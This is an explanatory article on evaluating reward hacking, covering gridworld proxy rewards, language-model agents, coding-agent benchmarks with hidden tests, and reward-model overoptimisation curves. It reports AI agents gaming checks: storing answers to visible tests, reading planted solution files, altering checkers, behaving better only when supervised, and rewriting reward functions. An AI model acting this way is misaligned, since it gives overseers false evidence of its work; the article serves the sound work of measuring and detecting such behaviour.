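| Policy | R | R* |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Honest | 23.9 | 3.6 |

R gives these policies the same score. The scores also need a baseline, because a robot that never moves gets 20 points for the 20 cells that were clean at the start. R's useful range is therefore 20 to 24.

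When two policies tie on R, training is likely to settle on whichever is easier to find. Here the exploit is easier, because covering dirt takes one action while delivering it takes a sequence of moves, a pickup and a drop. Osei then trained a standard deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, on R with some extra guidance towards the dirt and the bin. The trained network scored 23 on R and 0 on R* because it covered two patches and delivered none.

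If the honest policy had scored far higher on R, a trained agent might have behaved well simply because the reward gave it no incentive to do otherwise, and an evaluator would learn little about the training method from that result. The scores of the hand-written policies help an evaluator detect this problem before training an agent.

A constructed world can also show where the error in R comes from. Osei proves that the rise in R over an episode equals the number of deliveries, plus the number of patches covered, plus any patch the robot is still carrying at the end. The last two terms are the error. Osei's published totals for the trained agent do not quite fit this formula, because a final R of 23 implies a rise of 3 and the accounting lists a rise of 2. The agent's score of zero on R* is not in doubt. The trained result also comes from a single fixed layout, unlike the comparison of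 hand-written policies.

### Language models in the gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the 2017 gridworlds into text. They first tested four language models without further training, for 100 episodes of at most 50 steps in each world. The prompts included the grid, the agent's symbol, the four possible moves and some recent history, but did not describe the goal, the rewards or the hazards. The table shows results for two of the models.

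| World | GPT-5-mini, R | GPT-5-mini, R* | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, R | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 28.09 | 13.39 | 25.80 | 12.30 |
| Tomato Watering | 13.26 | 3.41 | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Boat Race | 9.43 | 12.66 | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Safe Interruptibility | −33.36 | −17.77 | −1.64 | 41.27 |

In Absent Supervisor, the two scores differ by 30 points for every unsupervised step onto the marked tile, so GPT-5-mini's gap of 14.70 corresponds to 49 such steps in 100 episodes. A model that ignored the supervisor and always took the short route would make about 50. Çağatan and Zhao found that all four models preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was present. They call this specification gaming, but the models could not tell from the prompt that the tile was forbidden, so the gap is weak evidence that they were exploiting anything.

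Missing instructions explain part of the poor performance in Boat Race too. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its R* score from −9.06 to 21.96, still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without that instruction.

Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on R. Before training, all four sizes scored between about −47 and −63 on both rewards in Absent Supervisor, where a model that wanders for all 50 steps scores −50. After training, the two smallest models scored near zero on R* and far higher on R. Two of the three runs at 7 billion parameters reached about 25 on R and 10 on R*. The runs at 14 billion parameters reached about 40 on R and 25 on R*, although the researchers stopped them before they had fully converged.

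Training therefore opened a gap between the scores, but it also raised true performance by some 50 points or more, mostly because the models learned to reach the goal. If the untrained model is the base policy, this is not reward hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it, since true performance rose. Çağatan and Zhao stress the gap, which is real, but someone deciding whether the training was worthwhile also needs the R* score from before training.

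They also describe the gap as narrower at 14 billion parameters, though it is about 15 points for both of the larger sizes in their approximate figures. Given the route values above, an agent that crosses the tile in every episode cannot score more than 17 on R*, so the largest model must sometimes have taken the long route. It would score 40 and 25 if it crossed the tile whenever the supervisor was absent and took the long route in two-thirds of the supervised episodes. If so, it learned to behave better only while supervised. The saved episodes would show whether this happened.

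The result was starker in Boat Race, where the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models ended with about 22 on R and about 0 on R* because they stepped back and forth over one arrow tile. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, scored only about 2 points more on R but 48 more on R*.

Besides larger models, Çağatan and Zhao tried four remedies:

- A training method that compares individual actions taken from the same position, instead of whole episodes, led to the same behaviour.
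- Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it.
- Showing the model its last 10 steps instead of its last 2 made no difference.
- A small bonus for randomness in the model's output also failed to stop the exploits, and a bonus ten times as large made the output incoherent.

Their explanation is that the models are competent enough to find a nearby source of reward at once, and so never try the safe alternative. This may be true, but better exploration would not be enough in Absent Supervisor. When the supervisor is absent, R gives 47 points for the short route and 41 for the long one, so a model that had tried both would still get more reward from the short one. The flaw is in R, which all four remedies leave unchanged.

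### Checking how a good score came about

Qwen3-235B-Thinking's score of 41.27 in Safe Interruptibility looks like a success. In this world, the path to the goal crosses a tile that shuts the agent down half the time, and a button elsewhere disables the shutdown. The designer wants the agent not to press the button. R* counts only the episodes without a shutdown, so it can be high even when R, which counts all episodes, is below zero.

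When Çağatan and Zhao read the model's reasoning, they found that it had mistaken the letter marking the shutdown tile for an item to collect. It walked straight onto the tile, and when the shutdown came, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up". The model did not resist interruption because it did not know it could be interrupted. A different symbol for the tile might have changed its behaviour completely.

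Leike and colleagues acknowledged that this R* only approximates what they meant by safe interruptibility. It is also not very sensitive, since the extra steps needed to press the button lower the score by only 4 points. Gallego recorded whether the agent stepped on the button, which measures the behaviour of interest directly.

Equal scores can be just as misleading. In Tomato Watering, Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both R and R*, so it had not used the bucket, but it had also watered few tomatoes, since Çağatan and Zhao estimate the maximum R* at about 15. In Boat Race, the difference between the scores has no direct meaning because R counts arrow tiles and steps, while R* counts progress around the track.

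One of Gallego's experiments shows why an evaluator should check whether each score rose or fell. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each gridworld several times, and between rounds it reflected on the reward it had received and rewrote its own instructions. In a world where the shortest path pushes a box permanently into a corner, this raised the median R from 44 to 45 and lowered R* from 38 to 35, compared with a fixed prompt, which fits reward hacking. In Boat Race, the same procedure lowered R* from 20 to −10, and Gallego calls this reward hacking too. But R also fell, from 10 to −5, so the model did worse on the task by both measures.

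Evaluators can plant exploits and log their use instead of inferring exploits from scores. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this with text-based games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They gave the model access to a mock file system containing, for example, a hidden file with the solution or buggy game code. A program flags every episode in which the model reads the file or uses the bug. Across 12 models, the average rate was 12.7 percent for the hidden solution and 34.8 percent for the bug. Rates generally rose as the games became harder, and explicitly forbidding such behaviour lowered them, but not to zero.

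This method does not require a complete R*, but it detects only the exploits that the designers planted. It also counts a model as exploiting the test if the model opens the solution file and then ignores it. Roth and colleagues found that a model's rate for one kind of exploit did not predict its rate for another. For instance, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60 percent of runs but tampered with them in only 5.7 percent.

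### Stipulated goals and small worlds

One objection to these tests is that the researchers decide which reward counts as "true". Pan and colleagues, for example, used an insulin simulator in which they trained on a medical measure of the patient's health risk and took the expected cost of treatment as the true objective. Larger networks lowered the risk but used so much insulin that treatment became more expensive, which counts as a failure. A patient who cares most about health would treat health risk as the true objective and count the same policy as a success.

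This limits what the test measures, but it does not make the test circular. The test measures how much of R* a method would deliver if a designer wanted R* but trained on R. Readers can judge separately whether anyone would want that R*, because its formula is written down. An evaluator can also score the same saved episodes under several candidate objectives without retraining, since R* played no part in training. If one method stays ahead under all of them, its lead does not depend on which of them the researchers chose.

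Another objection is that researchers build these worlds to produce failures. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises it against a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks until some of the models rewrote their own reward functions. The review rates this evidence only "weakly plausible", partly because such training conditions may not arise naturally. The objection also applies to the gridworlds, where Leike and colleagues expected the agents they trained to fail when R and R* differ, because those agents were not designed to handle the difference. Failure rates in such worlds therefore cannot be used to estimate how often deployed systems will fail.

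Using an environment that someone else built partly answers this objection. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026), which audits reinforcement learning on small published environments, concedes that their size is a limitation but points out that its authors did not tune the rules or rewards to produce their results. Comparisons between methods also depend less on how typical the environment is. If two methods train on the same R in the same environment and one ends with much higher R*, the difference is due to the methods, even if the environment is artificial. Further tests would be needed to show whether the methods rank the same way in other environments.

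Gallego rewrote five of the gridworld problems as office and software tasks, including a database migration and a compliance review, and reports that the gridworld findings held there too. Hidden test suites can stand in for the true objective, R*, in coding tasks, and large "gold" reward models can do so for open-ended text. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in settings that include a gridworld with a camera. Small gridworlds are still useful as an early screen, although, as Leike and colleagues note, a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none.

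## Using hidden tests to check coding agents

Nobody can write a formula for whether a compiler or a database works properly, so an evaluator of coding agents has to approximate the true objective, R*. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs. Developers usually give it a written specification and a set of automatic tests, and it revises its code until the tests pass. The flawed reward R is the share of these visible tests that the finished program passes. To estimate R*, the evaluator uses the share it passes of other tests, which are based on the same specification but hidden from the agent.

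An agent that repeatedly edits its code and reruns the visible tests is optimising for a higher R, even if nobody trains the model on those tests.

### Testing features alone and together

*SpecBench*, which the company Weco AI released in May 2026, applies this method to 30 programming tasks. The smallest is a parser for a common data format, with a reference version of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones.

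Each visible test checks one feature. An SQL database answers queries about tables of data, and in that task separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups. A hidden test may require all of these in a single query. The specification tells the agent that users will combine features, and every task has a reference program that passes both sets of tests, so the hidden tests do not ask for the impossible. The benchmark's main measure is

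gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

If the hidden pass rate is a fair estimate of true performance, the gap estimates J_E, the part of the score that comes from error in the reward.

Nearly every agent scored close to 100 percent on the visible tests, but hidden scores varied widely, and the largest gaps between the two occurred on the largest programs. In *SpecBench*, the 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rises by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

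This trend has an R² of only 0.21, so program length leaves most of the variation unexplained. The trend may also reflect how thinly the visible tests cover large programs. Short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines, or one per 96 lines, while long tasks average 54 for 45,600 lines, or one per 840 lines. Some hidden test sets are also small. The SQL database has only 11 hidden tests, so each one changes the hidden score by 9 percentage points.

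### Similar visible scores, different programs

*SpecBench* compares three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source agent that ran several other companies' models. An outer program calls the agent repeatedly and uses one of three strategies to decide which version of the code to develop next. Linear always continues from the latest version and returns the last one. Autoresearch also follows a single line of versions but keeps the one with the best visible score. AIDE maintains a tree of versions and usually extends the one that scores highest.

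Claude Code's visible scores were almost identical under all three strategies, and its hidden scores were 43 to 48 points lower. Codex had its highest hidden score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch. OpenCode had its lowest hidden score and its largest gap with AIDE. An evaluator with only the visible scores would have seen little difference between these combinations of agent and strategy. An evaluator who used hidden tests only with Codex would have recommended AIDE, which was the wrong choice for OpenCode.

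In one run on the C compiler task, Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines. Another version in the same run detected the visible test programs and returned stored answers for them. AIDE used the visible test score to select the final version, so it chose the one with stored answers, which passed more of those tests.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
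| Genuine C compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| C compiler with stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| SQL database whose features do not work together | 100% | 35% | 65 |

The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and under AIDE and Linear it grew late in the search. An earlier study by the same team, which the *SpecBench* paper reprints, had agents speed up small pieces of code that run on graphics chips. The visible score measured how fast the piece ran by itself, and the hidden score measured how fast a whole model trained with it. The visible score had improved without the hidden one on 26.4 percent of tasks after 10 steps of search, and on 57.8 percent after 100 steps.

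The study labels all such cases reward hacking, which is too broad. Doubling the speed of code that takes up 2 percent of training time shortens training by 1 percent. Measurement noise can easily hide an improvement of that size, even though the agent did what the developers wanted.

### Honest mistakes also produce a gap

*SpecBench* has the same problem with its labels. It calls its measure the "reward hacking gap" and treats any positive value as evidence that the agent gamed the visible tests. But a gap can also appear because the hidden tests combine features, which makes them harder than visible tests of single features. Suppose an agent gets each feature right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, and each hidden test needs four features. Without any gaming, the agent would pass 95 percent of the visible tests and 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent, of the hidden ones, which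 is a gap of about 14 points.

One of the benchmark's own cases has a gap of about this size. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, and neither the model nor its supervisors had used SpecBench's tests. The compiler passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. Nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs that it should have rejected. *SpecBench* says this is because the tests used to develop the compiler contained only valid programs. That is plausible, but SpecBench's visible tests also never check that the compiler rejects invalid programs, while 61 of its 299 hidden tests do. An agent that overlooks this requirement can therefore lose about 20 percentage points on the hidden tests without exploiting the visible ones.

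Honest work also tends to score slightly lower on hidden data than on public data. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with a shortcut that raised the public score but did not work on hidden data. Two language models judged 57.1 percent of the runs to be reward hacking. Among the other runs scored by accuracy, 69 percent did worse on the hidden data, but the median drop was half a percentage point, compared with 25 points for the hacking runs. The judges could see the hidden scores, so these figures do not independently confirm their verdicts. The figures do suggest that an evaluator should compare an agent's drop with the drop in known honest work, not with zero.

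Weaker models have larger gaps on *SpecBench*, the reverse of the trend that Pan and colleagues found in 2022. These gaps are at least as consistent with incompetence as with hacking. A weak model may get each database feature to work by itself but fail to design a program in which the features share information. When the *SpecBench* researchers inspected the programs, they found this failure often and deliberate exploits rarely. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes the gap, which is a difference in test outcomes, from direct observation of an agent storing answers or tampering with tests.

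Reward hacking does not require intent, so the benchmark's label is defensible even for programs with isolated features. But the cause matters for fixing the problem. Visible tests of feature combinations should help if an agent can combine the features but has no incentive to, and should make little difference if it lacks the ability. When *SpecBench* added such tests, the gap on the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9 (a difference of only about three hidden tests), the gap on the C compiler rose by 25 points, and the gap on several other tasks barely changed. Missing incentives therefore explain some of the gaps, but probably not most of them.

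A small gap does not show that the code is good either, since C compilers that did not work at all had a gap of 0, the same as a perfect compiler. Evaluators should rank methods by hidden pass rate and use the gap only to see how misleading the visible score was.

### Counting exploits among passing solutions

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) write that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is "not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking". Their main environment is an arithmetic puzzle that does not need hidden tests. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it returns both its answer and the file that checks the answer. R is 1 if the returned checker accepts the answer, and R* is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. The original checker accepts only correct answers, so if R = 1 and R* = 0, the model has changed the puzzle or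 the checker.

They trained eight models on this R by reinforcement learning, and two learned to cheat. They then gave the remaining models preliminary training on 15,599 examples from a stronger model, about 1.2 percent of which contained cheating. After reinforcement learning, several of these models cheated, one in over 96 percent of its final test runs.

To find out whether the habit carried over to ordinary programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues had to distinguish exploits from bugs. They showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. A language model acting as a monitor then read each solution along with both sets of tests. It flagged solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers that could not work in general. A general algorithm with a mistake in it counted as an ordinary failure. Their measure is

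exploit rate = flagged solutions ÷ solutions that pass the visible tests

The denominator leaves out solutions that fail the visible tests because they neither solve the problem nor exploit R. If it included them, a model too weak to pass any visible test would have an exploit rate of zero, even without any evidence that it avoids cheating. The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison, as in this invented example.

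| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions written | 100 | 100 |
| Solutions that pass the visible tests | 20 | 90 |
| Exploits among them | 10 | 18 |
| Exploits per solution written | 10% | 18% |
| Exploits per passing solution | 50% | 20% |

Model B produces more exploits, but someone who accepts whatever passes the visible tests is much more likely to receive one from model A.

On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 4 percent before any of this training to 41 percent after it. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 3 to 38 percent. On harder LeetCode problems, the rates reached only 10 to 14 percent.

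The exploit rate can rise without any increase in exploits. Suppose a model writes 60 honest passing solutions and 10 exploits, a rate of 14 percent. If further training cuts the honest solutions to 20 and leaves the exploits at 10, the rate rises to 33 percent. Reporting both counts shows which one changed. The monitor also makes mistakes, matching human verdicts in 75 to 97 percent of cases depending on the model and the problem set, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

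### Planting shortcuts that leave a record

Detecting the use of planted shortcuts, like those in the text-based games of Roth and colleagues, does not depend on a monitor's judgement. Agents used a shortcut in 17.2 percent of runs, averaged over all 12 models and the four kinds of shortcut in those games. Individual models averaged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. A run consists of three consecutive games and counts as an exploit if the agent uses a shortcut in any of them. If the games were independent, an exploit rate of 6 percent per game would produce a rate of 17 percent per run, so these figures are not comparable with rates per task.

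Another measure from the games is the *hack-free win rate*, the share of wins among games in which the model took no shortcut, which averaged 52.1 percent. It is meant to isolate skill, but models take shortcuts more often in harder games. Excluding the games with shortcuts leaves an easier set, which may overstate the skill of the models that take the most shortcuts.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) extended the method to 89 practical computing and programming tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each task, and used software to record every time an agent read or changed one of these files. They ran five agents with five versions of the instructions. The table gives the share of tasks in which each agent opened or changed the planted files under three of those versions.

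| Model | No warning | General warning against unintended solutions | Explicit ban on reading the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because designers can forbid cheating but do not know in advance which loopholes exist. This warning reduced the rate for four of the models and raised it for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

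The paper calls its rates a lower bound on reward hacking because agents may also use exploits that nobody planted. That holds only if every recorded access is reward hacking. According to the paper, a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the note as printed only explains what the files are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read a test file, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without it. The software counts this run the same way as one in which an agent copies the solution and conceals it.

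*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) points out that an agent can invalidate its score by reading a file even when no rule forbids it. A record of the agent reading such a file is therefore good evidence that the score no longer measures the intended skill, but weaker evidence that the agent meant to cheat. The record also doesn't show whether the finished work is correct, so the evaluator still needs a good hidden test.

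Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification, so only an exploit can pass them. The models exploited 78 to 100 percent of these tasks. On EvilGenie, another benchmark for reward hacking, the same models used exploits at most 2 percent of the time. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four on the planted folder and the lowest on ImpossibleBench.

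### Tests that reject correct work

Hidden tests can also reject good programs, in which case the hidden score understates true performance. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 tasks from real software projects. In each task, the agent reads a report of a problem and changes the code to fix it. It succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests that the project's developers wrote to check their own fix. A different but valid fix can fail these tests.

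OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them:

- In 35.5 percent, the tests demanded particular details of implementation. One set of tests required a function with a specific name that the task description never mentioned, so any solution that used another name failed.
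- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one case the developers had fixed three problems at once, and the description covered only one of them.
- The other 5.1 percent had miscellaneous faults.

These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that its model often failed. They correspond to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 percent of the 500, if none of the unaudited tasks is faulty. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, so faulty tests could have accounted for most of the remaining failures.

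Overly strict tests can also reward a model for having seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its reasoning showed that it knew from the software's release notes about a required parameter that the task description did not ask for.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, its report on the audit, estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Investigators working with AI agents found faults in 200 tasks, and a separate team of engineers found faults in 249. Some of the faulty tests were too weak rather than too strict. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, had already found that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable.

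Faulty tests are concentrated in the tasks that models fail to solve, where an evaluator is most likely to mistake the faults for difficulty. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. To confirm a suspected fault, they had an AI agent write a different but reasonable fix and ran the tests on it. In a sample of tasks they used for training, the tests rejected correct fixes in 74 percent of the tasks that a small model never solved, compared with 20 percent of those it sometimes solved. After they removed or repaired the faulty tasks, models trained on the audited set scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two separate benchmarks.

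The same kinds of tests accept many wrong solutions. Zhang and colleagues showed that at least 26.1 percent of the distinct passing solutions in their audited tasks were wrong. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write extra tests for 4,487 passing solutions from five coding benchmarks, and found that 34.4 percent violated a requirement of the task. Correcting for this lowers the overall success rate from 50.6 to 33.2 percent. But they didn't check the solutions that had failed, so the true success rate may be higher than 33.2 percent if the original tests also rejected correct work.

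These errors can make a method that solves fewer tasks score higher on the hidden tests. Suppose method A solves 70 percent of tasks and method B solves 60 percent, and no wrong solution passes. The hidden tests accept 95 percent of B's correct solutions because B follows the original developers' conventions, but only 70 percent of A's. A then scores 49 percent and B scores 57 percent. Adding more tasks would not correct the ranking, because the tests would still reject A's correct solutions more often than B's.

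### Validating a hidden test

Benchmark designers usually check that the tests fail on the original code and pass on the reference solution. This shows that a task is solvable, but not that the tests accept other correct solutions or reject wrong ones. An evaluator should do the following before trusting a hidden score:

1. **Match every test to the specification.** If a test requires something that the agent could not learn from the specification or the existing code, add the requirement to the specification or drop the test. Zhang and colleagues found that when they added missing requirements, a small model solved the repaired tasks about two more times in every eight attempts.
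2. **Run the tests on the starting code.** A test for a new feature that passes before the agent has done anything provides no evidence about the agent's work.
3. **Run them on several correct solutions.** Someone who has not seen the tests should write at least one of these, using a different design from the reference solution. This is especially important if an AI system wrote the tests. *VerifierBench* (2026) compared 36 ways of having AI agents write such checks, and all of them were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones.
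4. **Run them on wrong solutions that nearly work.** Include one that stores the answers to the visible tests and one that handles each feature separately. *Veritas* (2026) examined 146 tasks from one agent benchmark and found 33 in which the official check rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted a near miss.
5. **Measure the gap for honest work.** Score the correct solutions, and some ordinary imperfect ones that nobody tuned to the visible tests, on both sets. Their gap shows how much harder the hidden tests are.
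6. **Inspect the extremes.** Read the tasks that no agent solves, where faulty tests are common, and a sample of the programs that pass. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a fluid-simulation task that gave full marks to a 134-line program that simulated nothing and used formulas printed in the specification.
7. **Keep the tests and their answers out of reach.** Remove solutions from the project's history as well as from its current files. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from that history. If anyone uses the hidden scores to choose between checkpoints, prompts or search strategies, write new hidden tests for the final comparison.

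## Comparing rival methods under an ideal and an imperfect test

A hidden test or a simulator can measure how well one finished system meets the true objective. A designer who is choosing between training methods and can still change the reward also needs to know whether a low true score comes from incompetence or reward hacking.

### Training each method twice

An evaluator can separate these cases by training each method once on the correct reward R* and once on the flawed reward R, then scoring every result by both. This works only where R* is available for training, usually in a simulator. The scores below are hypothetical.

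| Method | Trained on | Score on R | Score on R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | R* | 88 | 90 |
| A | R | 95 | 40 |
| B | R* | 74 | 75 |
| B | R | 80 | 70 |

When both methods train on R, A scores higher on the imperfect test (95 to 80) but B scores higher on the ideal test (70 to 40), which is a rank reversal. A is still the stronger learner, since it leads 90 to 75 when both train on R*.

The *misspecification loss* of a method is the true performance it loses by training on the flawed reward:

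loss = J_R*(policy trained on R*) − J_R*(policy trained on R)

The loss is 90 − 40 = 50 for A and 75 − 70 = 5 for B. A's well-behaved policy would have scored 88 on R, so exploiting the loophole raised A's score on R by only 7 points and lowered its score on R* by 50.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* calls a reward misspecified if the best possible policy for it does worse on the true objective than the best one for R*. Misspecification loss makes the same comparison for the policies a method actually finds, so two methods can have very different losses with the same reward.

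A method that learns nothing has a loss of zero, so a small loss is not a reason to choose a method. If the designer knows that the reward is flawed and cannot fix it, the relevant scores are 40 for A and 70 for B. The losses are useful when the designer can fix the reward. A team using B would gain only 5 points from a correct reward, but 20 if it also switched to A.

Designers often do not know whether their reward has a particular flaw. Let p be the probability that it is correct. The expected true scores are

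A: 90p + 40(1 − p)

B: 75p + 70(1 − p)

A leads by 15 points if the reward is correct and trails by 30 if it is flawed. If p is the probability that the reward is correct, A has the higher expected score when 15p > 30(1 − p), that is, when p is above 2/3. At p = 0.8 the expected scores are 80 for A and 74 for B, and at p = 0.5 they are 65 and 72.5. This calculation covers only one possible flaw and assumes that the designer cares about the average. A designer who could not tolerate a true score of 40, which A gets if the reward is flawed, would want p to be much higher before choosing A.

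Each score should be an average over several runs with different random seeds, reported with a confidence interval.

### Comparing curves instead of points

The calculation assumes each method has one true score for each reward. In practice the score also depends on how far training has optimised the reward, since true performance can rise and then fall as training continues. If A's training had stopped earlier, A might have scored 80 on R* and beaten B.

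*Chasing the Tail* (2025) illustrates why it matters which answers a reward is wrong about. Suppose an answer's true value is its percentile among all the answers the starting policy might give. One proxy reverses the order of the better half of the answers, and another reverses the order of the worse half. Both still place every answer in the better half above every answer in the worse half, so each ranks 75 percent of pairs correctly. The table gives the average true percentile of the answer that best-of-n returns.

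| Samples drawn (n) | Better half reversed | Worse half reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 66 | 78 |
| 100 | 51 | 99 |

Both proxies look useful at n = 4, but at n = 100 the proxy that is wrong about good answers has lost almost all of its gain. *Chasing the Tail* found the same pattern. When there were errors among the best answers, performance could look acceptable at a small KL divergence and then collapse as the divergence grew.

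Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such curves for language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a *gold reward model*, a large fixed model whose scores they treated as the true objective. This model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

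Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The positive numbers α and β depend on the optimisation method and the proxy. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. They note that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

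Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak of each curve. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). One caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's position, α/(2β), as the maximum score. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the score is β times d.

The fitted coefficients appear only in charts, so this example uses invented ones, with β = 0.2 for both methods, α = 1 for best-of-n and α = 0.6 for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = 7.39, a KL divergence of about 55.

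| KL divergence | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 55 | Out of reach | 1.48 (peak) |

An evaluator will prefer best-of-n when comparing the methods at a KL divergence of 4, but reinforcement learning when comparing their peaks. At a KL divergence of 10, where best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples, the methods are practically tied.

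In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve and to over-optimise, but it reached a higher peak gold score. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimise, because a policy can change a great deal without affecting the reward, while a small, well-chosen change can have a large effect. The methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score. For choosing a method in practice, it is more useful to plot both scores against something the user has to pay for, such as computing time.

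Gao and colleagues also tested a *KL penalty*, which subtracts more from the reward the further the policy moves from its starting point. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. It affected the gold score much as stopping early did, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings. If a method with a KL penalty beats one without, the evaluator should therefore check whether stopping the unpenalised run earlier would have done as well.

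These curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes, which brought the gold score back up to 0.55.

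Larger policies did not over-optimise more in these experiments. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. All the models were of the GPT-3 generation, and Gao and colleagues caution that the curves may not hold for models able to manipulate the reward deliberately.

### How much pressure the data can support

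Gao and colleagues found that more comparison data gave higher gold scores, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min{ log M, K } )

In this argument, optimisation amounts to picking the best of many random draws. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is roughly √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. A policy whose divergence is limited to K can choose the best of about e^K answers, but M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers, so the smaller of these two numbers limits the gain.

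The exact upper limit on the gain is σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the chance that an answer in the pool is relevant to a given prompt. With M = 10,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, a budget of K = 2 limits the gain to 2 standard deviations. Raising K to 5.3 lifts the limit to 3.3, and raising it further has no effect. With ten times as many comparisons, the limit would rise to 3.9 if K also rose to about 7.6.

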